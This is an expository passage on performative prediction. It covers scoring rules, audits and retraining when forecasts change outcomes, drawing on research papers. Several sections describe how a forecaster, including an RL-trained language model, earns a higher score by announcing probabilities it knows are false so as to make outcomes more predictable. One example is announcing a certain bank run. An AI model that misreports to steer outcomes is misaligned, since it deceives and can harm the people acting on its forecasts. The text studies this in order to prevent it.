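Randomised trials have limits too. They need many teams, and doctors who work in both arms may carry the model's advice from one to the other. A trial also tests the model together with the way staff use it at the time, so a later change in either can make its result outdated. If doctors in both arms withdraw life support from the same patients, the trial will find no difference between the arms, even if some of those patients could have recovered.

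## Does rewarding accuracy make honest forecasts pay?

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast is guaranteed to earn the best expected score, but this guarantee fails when the forecast can affect the outcome. A forecaster can then raise her score either by matching the outcome more closely or by making the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. The second method sometimes rewards her for announcing a forecast that she knows is wrong.

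The quadratic score separates neatly into these two parts. If she reports p and the event then has probability q, her expected score is

[q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)².

The bracketed term is the expected score for honestly reporting q. It is lowest, at 0.5, when q is 50%, and rises to 1 as q approaches 0 or 1. The last term is a penalty for the gap between the report p and the probability q. For a performative prediction, q is f(p), so changing the report changes both terms.

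### The simplest case

Suppose the response is a straight line with slope a and fixed point p*, so that f(p) = p* + a(p − p*). If the predictor adds d to the honest forecast and reports p* + d, the probability of the event moves by ad and the report misses it by (1 − a)d. Putting these into the formula gives an expected score of

p*² + (1 − p*)² + 2a(2p* − 1)d − 2(1 − 2a)d².

The first two terms are the score for honesty. The next is proportional to d and the last to d², so when d is tiny the last term hardly matters. A small enough misreport in the right direction therefore always pays, unless a is zero or p* is exactly 50%. If a is below 1/2, the score peaks at d = a(2p* − 1) / [2(1 − 2a)], and the best report is

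p = [2p*(1 − a) − a] / [2(1 − 2a)],

provided that this lies between 0 and 1.

With a fixed point of 60% and a slope of 0.4, the predictor scores highest by reporting 80%. The event then happens 68% of the time, and the predictor's average score is 0.536, compared with 0.52 for honestly reporting 60%. The table lists the best report for other slopes with the same fixed point.

| Slope of the response | Best report | How often the event happens | Expected score |
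|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 0.523 |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.521 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.920 |

In the top row people react against the forecast, so the predictor makes the event more certain by announcing less than the honest figure. At slopes of 1/2 or more, the d² term no longer limits how far the predictor shifts its report, and the best report is always 0% or 100%. The error is largest for slopes in the middle of the range. At a slope of 0.9 almost any forecast nearly comes true, so the predictor can claim certainty and be off by only four points.

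In the bank-run example, the best honest forecasts, 10% and 90%, each score 0.82. A predictor that maximized its score would instead announce a 100% chance of a run. The run would then happen 94.6% of the time, and the predictor would score 0.892.

A rough idea of how readers react is enough to create the incentive, because the predictor's expected score depends only on its average estimate of f(p).

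### Why every proper rule has this problem

Any scoring rule gives a forecaster a stake in the event, equal to the difference between her score if it happens and her score if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, the stake is 4p − 2, where p is the probability she reports, so a forecaster who reports 60% scores 0.4 more if the event happens. If reporting a slightly higher probability makes the event more likely, she gains the stake times the increase in the event's probability. Her loss in accuracy depends on the square of the misreport, so it is negligible when the misreport is small.

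An honest report strictly between 0% and 100% can therefore be the best one only if the stake is zero or the response is flat at that point. Under a strictly proper rule, the stake rises steadily with the forecast, so it is zero at no more than one forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best report is also a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero, because the fixed point would have to fall exactly where the stake is zero or the curve is flat. The theorem does not cover reports of 0% and 100%, which can be both honest and optimal.

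A predictor can still gain by misreporting when its influence is weak. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point between 0% and 100%, there is a response with a slope below 1 and no other fixed point under which the predictor scores better by misreporting. Their proof starts from an extreme case in which every forecast comes true. The predictor then scores highest by forecasting either 0% or 100%, depending on the rule. Weakening the response very slightly makes that forecast slightly false, but it still scores higher than the only true one.

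*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a related result that also covers forecasts conditional on an action. An ordinary proper scoring rule can fail whenever some outcomes are easier to predict than others, which is always the case under a strictly proper rule.

### How wrong can the best report be?

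For two outcomes, the error of a best report between 0% and 100% is

p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (stake at p) / (rate at which the stake rises with p).

The quadratic score's stake rises at a constant rate of 4, so the error is the slope times p − 1/2. In the main example that is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the error for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a slope of at most L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. For example, if moving the forecast by one point moves the outcome's probability by 0.05 points, the forecast would be off by at most 2.5 points under the quadratic score and about 1.1 points under the logarithmic score.

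The logarithmic score does better partly because its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. In the main example, the predictor would report about 73% for an event that then happens 65% of the time, a gap of 8 points instead of 12. In the bank example, the predictor would announce about 97% instead of 100%, which would barely help the depositors.

A predictor can have a small error and still have a large effect on events. One of the paper's examples has a single fixed point, at 80%. Below 80%, each percentage point taken off the forecast lowers the real probability by 0.97 points. Raising the forecast above 80% has no further effect. Under the quadratic score, the best report is 0%, and the event then happens 2.4% of the time. An auditor would rate the predictor as excellent, even though the only honest forecast was 80% and the predictor's report almost prevented the event. There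 is therefore no useful limit on how far the best report can be from the fixed point when slopes can come arbitrarily close to 1.

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated random responses with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that would follow if the predictor announced that outcome as certain, and blended these for every report in between. They then found the report with the highest quadratic score in 948 of 1,000 cases. The other 52 did not finish within two minutes.

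The error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the five reported probabilities and the five actual ones. The mean error was 0.100, roughly the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half the errors were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The mean distance from the best report to the fixed point was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from an even split, and this mattered somewhat more than how strongly the forecast influenced events.

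In this toy simulation, the responses are linear and random, not fitted to data on how people react, and the predictor knows them perfectly. The simulation shows that large errors aren't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't show how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

The error formula suggests a remedy, which is to choose a rule whose stake is always small compared with the rate at which it rises. An exponential rule does this. It pays

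e^(Kp) × (1 − p + 1/K) if the event happens, and e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it does not.

The stake is e^(Kp), which grows at K times its current value, so the error equals the slope of the response divided by K. With K = 50, the predictor in the main example would report 61.3% for an event that happens 60.5% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to prove that a designer can make the error as small as desired if there are two outcomes and the slope has a known limit.

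The drawback is that the stakes are very uneven. With K = 50, the rule penalises the same small misreport about 72 billion times as heavily near 75% as near 25%. No one could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and training on the rule would give an AI model almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right. The stake is also always positive, so the predictor always prefers the event to happen. In the bank example, this rule favours a forecast of just over 90%.

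A cleverer scoring rule would still have this unevenness. Suppose the designer wants errors below one percentage point for every response with a slope between −1 and 1. When people react against forecasts, the predictor can make the event more likely by announcing slightly less than the honest figure. To deter this, the rule must give the predictor a noticeably larger stake at the honest forecast than just below it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that across roughly half the scale, the stake has to grow by at least 50% every two percentage points, which compounds to nearly sixtyfold over twenty points.

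With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule, however impractical, can make the error arbitrarily small. The proof uses the expected score of an honest report, which varies with the forecast. With two outcomes, the forecast is a single probability that can only move up or down, and the designer can make the score curve sharply as it moves. With three, the forecast can also change in ways that leave this score the same. The proof constructs a case in which changing the report in this way shifts the actual probabilities towards outcomes that score higher. Making the score function steeper doesn't help, because it raises the gain from misreporting along with the penalty.

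However, the proof shows only that a small error is unavoidable. For weak responses, this error is about 1.3% of the limit on the slope, in the distance measure used for the simulation. So the theorem rules out perfect rules for three outcomes, but the best available rule could still be good.

### Adding audits

Regulators can investigate and fine a financial institution that misstates a key figure. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) asks whether the threat of an audit would keep forecasters honest. In the model, p is the probability an event would have if the forecast did not influence it, and p̂ is the probability the expert announces. The expected penalty is (k/2)(p̂ − p)², where k combines the chance of being caught with the size of the fine.

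Chan considers two kinds of influence. In the "drift" model the probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast, which is the straight-line response from above with slope α. If k is above 4α − 2, the best report under Chan's version of the quadratic score (half the scale used here) is

p̂ = p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1. Without audits k is zero, and this is the earlier formula. With p at 60% and α at 0.4, the report falls from 80% to 63.3% when k is 2, and to 60.4% when k is 20. It never quite reaches 60%. Like the loss of accuracy, the audit penalty grows with the square of the lie, so the smallest lies are almost free however large the fine. Chan proves that no strictly proper rule combined with such audits makes the report p optimal, except when p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

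In the "reversion" model, confident forecasts pull the event's probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because she is far ahead in the polls. Chan finds that experts then understate their confidence. But an expert counts as honest in the model only if she reports p, the probability before the forecast has had any effect, and here p is no longer a fixed point. If p is 80% and the expert announces 80%, the event happens only 69% of the time. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting probability, is about 73%. Without audits, an expert maximizing the quadratic score would announce 68%, and the event would happen 76% of the time. So part of what is treated as manipulation in Chan's model, the move from 80% to 73%, correctly allows for the forecast's effect. The rest, from 73% to 68%, is an attempt to keep the outcome predictable.

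Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy. The expert then faces only the audit penalty, so the best report is p. However, the auditor must be able to tell how far the forecast was from p, the number the client hired the expert to find. A fixed salary also gives the expert little reason to study the question, and in the reversion model it would lead the expert to give the 80% forecast that fails to come true. Chan also sees no obvious way to impose an audit penalty on an AI system.

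### Scoring only the mismatch

Boeken and colleagues propose keeping only one of the two parts of the score, the penalty for the mismatch (p − q)². With no reward for certainty, every fixed point would have a penalty of zero and every other report would have a larger one. No ordinary scoring rule can do this, because it scores each report against a single outcome, which isn't enough to determine q.

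Two outcomes are enough to calculate a penalty that averages exactly (q − p)². Suppose the predictor announces the same p for two similar cases that turn out independently. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting p from each outcome and multiplying the results gives the penalty, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens in both cases, p² if it happens in neither, and −p(1 − p) if it happens in one. In the main example, reporting 80% carries an average penalty of 0.0144 and reporting 60% carries none, which removes the gain from exaggerating.

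As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (2026), the drawback is that whoever pays for the forecast has to estimate the mismatch. The estimate can be arbitrarily noisy, as long as it is right on average. A lender or a hospital with many similar cases could manage this, but a newspaper forecasting a run on one particular bank could not, because it has only one outcome to observe. The two cases must also be independent. If one panic hits both banks, the average penalty includes the tendency of their outcomes to move together, and a predictor that can influence that tendency can use it to improve its score.

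### Objectives that take the outcome as given

Another approach keeps the ordinary score but changes what the predictor maximizes. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes it produces. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when each forecast is judged on the outcomes that forecast would produce. In the main example, 80% is optimal but not stable, because it makes the event happen 68% of the time, and a forecast of 68% would score better on those outcomes. Only 60% is stable. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

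Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast p and scores well by matching q, while the other chooses q and scores well by matching f(p). If they move at the same time, the only equilibria are honest forecasts. If the player choosing p moves first, knowing that the other will respond, it chooses 80%.

Low regret, where regret is the gap between the predictor's score and a rival's, guarantees honesty only if the rival predicts the same outcomes as the predictor. Under this definition, a predictor who always says 80% has an average regret of 0.029 and an honest one has none. Some researchers instead let the rival's forecasts produce their own outcomes. The honest predictor then has a regret of 0.016, because it would have scored better by saying 80%, and a learner that drives this regret to zero ends up misreporting.

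The training method matters for the same reason. Many reinforcement learning methods try out forecasts and make the higher-scoring ones more likely, rather than adjusting each forecast towards the observed outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such methods would favour the performatively optimal report. Developers now train language models to forecast this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used five strictly proper rules as rewards for the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b. Most of the trained versions beat the original. Training on the Brier score, which is equivalent to the quadratic score, gave the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration.

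That experiment used the same training data for every rule, so the forecasts could not increase the reward by changing the outcomes. If developers applied the same method to live forecasts that people acted on, the reward would also reflect the forecasts' effect on the outcome. Switching among the five rules would not prevent this, since all five are strictly proper.

Stability and low regret of the first kind remove the reward for misreporting, but they don't specify which fixed point the predictor should reach, and they can't yield an honest forecast where no fixed point exists. Oesterheld and colleagues add that training may not converge, and that a trained model may optimize for a different objective on questions unlike those in its training. Other proposals keep the reward for accuracy and try to cancel the gain from influencing the outcome, for example by making predictors compete,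 as in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024).

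## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed?

Developers usually retrain an out-of-date model on recent data. If the model has changed those data, retraining is like a newspaper correcting its last forecast, and repeating it may or may not lead to a model that stops changing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built their theory around this practice. They replace the response function, which gives one outcome for each forecast, with a distribution map D. For a model with parameters θ, the numbers that define it, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that people produce once that model is in use. A credit model, for instance, may change both who defaults and what applicants report about themselves, and D(θ) covers both.

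A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

As with single forecasts, the performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, while a performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces. A stable model can still be inaccurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the economists' fixed points were exactly correct predictions, but a machine-learning model may be too simple to predict well even when nobody reacts to it.

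Suppose a company's software predicts how many days a repair will take, and its crews plan their work around the prediction. The software predicts the same number of days, t, for every repair. Repairs then take 1 + 0.5t days on average, with a variance of 0.1(t − 4)². As t rises toward 4, repairs take longer on average but vary less. The company judges the predictions by squared error, which is lowest when the prediction equals the average repair time in the records. Retraining on repairs made under the prediction t therefore replaces t with 1 + 0.5t.

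| Announced days | Average repair | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1.75 | 1.88 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 2 (stable) | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.57 (optimal) | 2.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Each retraining halves the distance to the stable value, 2. But the performative risk is (1 − 0.5t)² + 0.1(t − 4)², which is lowest at t = 18/7, or about 2.57. That forecast is too high by more than a quarter of a day, but it makes repair times less variable, and the risk falls from 0.40 at the stable value to 0.29. If the variance did not depend on t, the stable forecast would also be optimal.

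### Learning and steering

A new model can reduce its error by describing the current data better or by changing the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects. Let φ be the model now in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers the first term, the new model's loss on current data. Steering lowers the bracketed term, the change in that loss when people react to the new model.

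When the company changes its forecast from 2 days to 2.57, the first term rises from 0.40 to 0.73. The second term is −0.44, so the total is 0.29. The whole improvement therefore comes from steering. An analyst who tested the 2.57 forecast on existing records would reject it. If the company deployed it anyway and then retrained, the next forecasts would be 2.29 and 2.14, moving back toward 2.

This also makes a stable model much easier to recognise than an optimal one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check stability by retraining a model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

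### When retraining settles down

Retraining converges if people do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction with the sensitivity ε. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. They measure that difference with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one set of data into the other.

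The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity with constant γ means that the slope of the average loss rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best-fitting model. Smoothness with constant β means that moving a data point by one unit changes this slope by at most β. If both conditions hold and ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

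The proof compares two models, a distance d apart, and what retraining turns them into:

1. The data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. The slope of the average loss at any given point therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. The second model's replacement fits the second set best, so the slope there is zero on the second set and at most βεd on the first.
4. If the two replacements are a distance r apart, strong convexity makes the slope at that same point at least γr on the first set. Hence γr ≤ βεd, and r ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

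If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings any two models closer together, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the repair example, γ/β is 1 and the sensitivity ε is at most 0.6, provided that announcements change only the average and spread of repair times and not the shape of their distribution. The theorem then guarantees that each retraining removes at least 40% of the remaining distance to that model, and in this example it removes half.

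Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does:

- If the data jump as the model changes, there may be no stable model. In the hospital with the 70% threshold, for example, retraining swings between 20% and 90%. (Calibrated random forecasts, described earlier, are one way round such jumps.)
- If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even a tiny influence can prevent convergence. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is 0.01θ. If θ is slightly positive, so is y, and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the best fit becomes 1, and so on.
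- If the loss is strongly convex but not smooth, a small shift in the data can move the best-fitting model a long way.
- If the sensitivity is γ/β or more, retraining can overshoot by more each time, like the producers in the steeper of the two markets discussed earlier.

These are worst cases, so a model that breaks one of the conditions may still settle.

Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, because their loss is not a convex function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the distribution map depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so two networks that make the same predictions produce the same data. This is more realistic, since most people see only the predictions. This version can guarantee convergence even when the loss is not convex in the parameters.

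The data may also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from sources that the model cannot affect. The condition for convergence relaxes to ε < γ/[(1 − α)β], so the sensitivity ε can be twice as large if at least half of the data is always outside the model's influence. But the stable model moves as the outside data change. The retrained models' total error beyond that of the stable model is at most proportional to the initial distance between the two plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when drift is slow but may work badly when it is rapid.

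### How often to deploy a new model

In practice, developers update a model from samples and must decide when to release the new version. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules. Under "greedy deploy", the developer releases the model after every update, and each update uses a single data point. Under "lazy deploy", the developer makes many updates offline between releases and collects more data before each successive release. Both schedules converge to the stable model if ε < γ/β.

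Lazy deployment needs fewer releases than greedy deployment but more data. To make the expected squared distance from the stable model a hundred times smaller, greedy deployment needs about a hundred times as many releases and a hundred times as much data. If the amount of data collected between releases grows as the square of the number of releases, lazy deployment needs only about ten times as many releases, but about a thousand times as much data. Using the extra data can be worthwhile if each release forces people to adapt to a new system.

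Greedy deployment works best when people react weakly to the model. Its pull towards the stable model is proportional to γ − εβ, which falls to zero as the sensitivity ε approaches the limit γ/β. Strong reactions slow lazy deployment less than greedy deployment, because lazy deployment is closer to full retraining.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same pattern in a credit-scoring simulation built on real loan data. The simulated applicants changed features such as their number of credit lines to improve their scores, but their likelihood of default stayed the same. Greedy deployment was better at a sensitivity of 0.001, while lazy deployment was much better at a sensitivity of 100, which is about ten thousand times the limit in the theorem.

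### Searching for the optimal model

A stable model may be far from optimal. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. If L is large, 2Lε/γ can exceed the distance between any two models under consideration.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the stable model can even be the worst one. In a version of its example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, every data point z equals 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The best fit to the data produced by θ is 0.8θ, so retraining from 1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but increases the loss on the data the new model produces, because that loss, the performative risk, is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0.

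To find the optimal model, developers can try small changes. If the repair company announced 2.1 days instead of 2, the error calculated from its existing records would rise from 0.40 to 0.41, but a trial would show that the actual error falls to 0.36. Repeated trials lead to the optimum if the performative risk is convex, because there are then no other low points where the search could get stuck. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and if blending two models never produces data with a higher loss than a mixture of the data from each. The risk can also be convex under much stronger reactions if announcements only shift and stretch the data, as they do in the repair example.

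Without convexity, the search has to cover all the models. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) adapts methods for bandit problems, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best by playing them. Deploying a model provides more information than playing a slot machine, because developers can use the resulting data to test every other model. Suppose a candidate has a loss of 0.9 on these data, and people's reaction to it could lower that by at most 0.3. Its loss after deployment would be at least 0.6, so if another model has already achieved 0.5, the developers can discard the candidate without deploying it.

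This method is guaranteed to approach the optimum, but it can be very slow. If the set of nearly optimal models has ten effective dimensions, halving the extra error that the theorem allows takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. Each deployment also affects people, and a lender might wait years after each one to learn who defaults.

A faster method is to model how people respond to predictions. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023), the developer deploys a varied set of models, uses the results to fit a simple model of people's response, and calculates the best predictor under that response. Part of the extra error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, and another part remains if the response model is wrong.

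A wrong response model can still be good enough. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ² when the forecast is θ, but the developer assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. With plenty of data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate of b is 0.175 and the resulting forecast is 63.5%. The true optimum is 63.4%. (The honest forecast, the one that comes true, is 59.5%.)

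### What past data cannot reveal

Modelling the response would be easier if developers could learn it from existing records, without trying out new models. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies how to estimate the outcome for a person with features x under any given prediction. This is difficult because a model normally makes only one prediction for each x, so the records don't include outcomes for the same kind of person under a different prediction.

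For example, suppose a lender's model predicts losses of 0.5x on a loan to someone with debt x, and actual losses average 0.6x. The prediction may have no effect, so that losses average 0.6x whatever the model predicts. Or losses may average 0.1x plus the prediction, because the lender charges more interest when the predicted loss is larger. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and collecting more records under the same model would not show which is right. But if a new model predicted 0.25x, losses would still average 0.6x under the first explanation and only 0.35x under the second.

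Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three situations in which the records can reveal the effect:

- The predictions contain random variation, such as noise added to protect privacy, so similar people receive different predictions.
- The predictive model is more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. If losses depend on debt only in a straight line but the model's predictions curve, any matching curve in the losses must come from the predictions.
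- The predictions fall into categories. People just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off reveals the effect of the category.

The last two also assume that the effects of features and predictions add together. Without that assumption, a cut-off reveals the effect only for people close to it. All three require developers to have recorded the predictions, which they often haven't.

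Simulations based on US census data support the analysis. Including the prediction as an input improved forecasts under a new model in each of the three favourable situations, but worsened them when the records could not identify the effect. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang still recommend such estimates only for small changes to a model, because estimates for larger changes depend more heavily on the assumptions.

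These simulations, like most experiments in this field, use real people's features but invented reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Collecting one would mean deploying many models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical. The theory explains what would happen for a given sensitivity, but there is little evidence of how sensitive real populations are.

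### Changing people and learning about them

Developers often try a model on a small sample of people before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well the results carry over if both the sample and the wider population react to the predictions. They prove upper limits on the model's extra error. The limits grow with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change after the predictions. The limits may also grow exponentially with the number of times the developers retrain on the sample, depending on how strong the reactions are.

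The limits allow for a worst case in which people's reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but false in the population. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a navigation app's predictions and make them come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. The better the app seemed to do in a San Francisco trial, the more misleading the trial would be about the Bay Area as a whole.

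Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. If predictions had caused those changes, the model's error in the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3, with 95% probability. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this limit and the changes in people's data for 0.29. The error is the logarithmic loss, on which a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.69. The guarantee is therefore loose, even though only 3% of the sample changed. In a second illustration, the limit rose as a simulated job centre assigned more people to training.

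There is therefore a trade-off between helping the people in a sample and learning from them. But the error itself may not rise when the limit on it does. Rodemann and colleagues also find that the first model, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee, and they suggest using later rounds only to estimate how many people respond. That is sensible if nothing is known about how people will react, but it could leave a larger error than retraining would if the population reacts in the same way as the sample. In the repair example, keeping a first forecast of one day would leave the error at 1.15, while retraining would reduce it to 0.40.

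### When the lowest error is the wrong goal

The repair company's error is lowest when it announces 2.57 days, even though it knows that repairs will then take 2.29. Customers wait longer than they would under the stable forecast, but squared error does not measure that delay. Performative optimality favors forecasts that lower error by steering outcomes, whether the steering helps or harms people.

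Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several harms that a measure of accuracy can miss. A company that profits from acting on its predictions may favour false positives, which one researcher calls "predatory predictions". Generative models can raise their score in ways that harm others without reducing their measured accuracy. Optimal rules can also be costly for people who adapt to them, such as loan applicants. The standard assumption that applicants are perfectly rational leads to optimal rules with the highest social burden in a broad class of alternatives. (Social burden is the cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted.)

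Stability removes this reward, but a stable equilibrium can still harm people, as it did at the hospital that kept denying treatment to group A. A developer who knows how people respond to predictions can instead judge models by their effects. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that the conditions that let developers estimate how predictions change outcomes also let them estimate other effects, such as whether people end up better off.

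If the repair company announces one day, repairs take 1.5 days on average, but the times vary widely. If it announces four days, every repair takes exactly three days. The forecast's error does not show whether customers would prefer speed or reliability.

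## What if the world reacts slowly or the model chooses actions?

The theory of retraining described so far assumes that a population's data depend only on the model now in use. In practice, earlier models also affect the data, because people take time to learn about a new model and change their habits, and a borrower who defaulted because of last year's model still has that default on file.

Suppose the repair company's crews adjust slowly. A forecast of t days still eventually leads to repairs of 1 + 0.5t days on average, but each month's average is 80% of last month's plus 20% of that eventual value. If the company raises its forecast from 2 days to 4, the average repair takes 2.2 days in the first month and gradually approaches 3. An analyst who measured the effect after one month would find only a fifth of the eventual effect. Monthly retraining still leads to the stable forecast of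 2 days, but each round removes only 10% of the remaining distance, instead of the half it would remove if crews adjusted immediately.

### Equilibrium when the data have a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next data distribution depends on both the last one and the model:

next data = Tr(last data; θ).

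An equilibrium now consists of a model and the data it is fitted to. The data must stop changing while the model stays in use, and the model must be the best fit to those data. Brown and colleagues call this a stable pair.

They measure memory and reaction with one number, ε. The next data may differ by at most ε times the difference in the last data plus ε times the difference in the model. If ε is below 1, any model that stays in use long enough produces data that settle down. Retraining reaches a unique stable pair if

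ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where γ and β are the convexity and smoothness constants of the loss. Without memory, the condition was ε < γ/β. For squared error, where γ/β is 1, memory therefore halves the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2.

A version of their example shows why. Let each outcome be 1 + 0.6 × the last outcome + 0.6 × the forecast. Retraining makes each forecast equal to the last outcome, so the outcomes run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on without limit. In any one round, raising the forecast by one point adds only 0.6 to the outcome. But if the forecast stays higher, the effect builds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, which is too strong for retraining to settle. The new condition is the old one applied to this long-run effect, ε/(1 − ε). A developer who estimated people's reaction from a single round could wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

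The condition is sufficient for retraining to converge, but not necessary. In the example of the slow repair crews, last month's average has a weight of 0.8, which violates the condition, but retraining still converges.

Some people may also learn about a new model sooner than others. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender with three groups of applicants, each a copy of 18,357 real credit records. One group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. The model settled in fewer rounds when the lender retrained it every round than when the lender waited for all the groups to catch up, but waiting required fewer retrainings when reactions were weak or moderate. With moderate reactions, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds if the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more if it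 waited. This difference disappeared once the model settled.

### Waiting for effects, or randomising

Slow reactions make the optimal model harder to find, because a short trial reveals only a small part of a model's influence. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study populations in which old effects fade by a constant factor each round, as with the repair crews. Their algorithms keep each decision in place for a while before measuring the result and making the next change. In the repair example, the company would have to wait 14 months for the old forecast's remaining effect to fall below 5%. Under convexity assumptions, the algorithms converge to the optimum almost as fast as standard methods do when past decisions have no lingering effect.

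Ray and colleagues tested these methods on data from SFpark, San Francisco's trial of parking prices that varied with demand. They modelled how drivers would react to price changes. In these simulations, the resulting prices brought occupancy closer to the city's target and lowered parking rates overall.

These guarantees still require limits on how people respond. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove those limits by letting the developer choose at random among the models used so far. They consider learning algorithms with low regret, which means that no single model would have done much better on the same data. They prove that a random choice among such an algorithm's models is approximately stable, because no single model would have a much lower average error on the data that the mixture produces. This holds even if a small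 change to the model causes a large change in how people respond, and even if the data depend on every model deployed before.

At the hospital with the 70% threshold, the forecasts never settle if the hospital retrains the model on only the latest records. If it retrains on all its records, in equal batches, the forecasts go from 90% to 55%, 67%, 73%, 62% and 67%, and gradually approach 70%. As with the random forecasts described earlier, the forecasts become stable, but the same majority of patients go without extra care.

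### When the model chooses actions

When the effects of earlier deployments persist, the problem resembles a sequence of decisions, because each deployment changes the situation the next model faces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers could treat it as reinforcement learning, with the data distribution as the state, although specialised methods learn more from each deployment because they use the data it produces.

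In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the environment determines the reward and the next state. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the rewards and the transitions between states depend on the deployed policy. A self-driving car, for example, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

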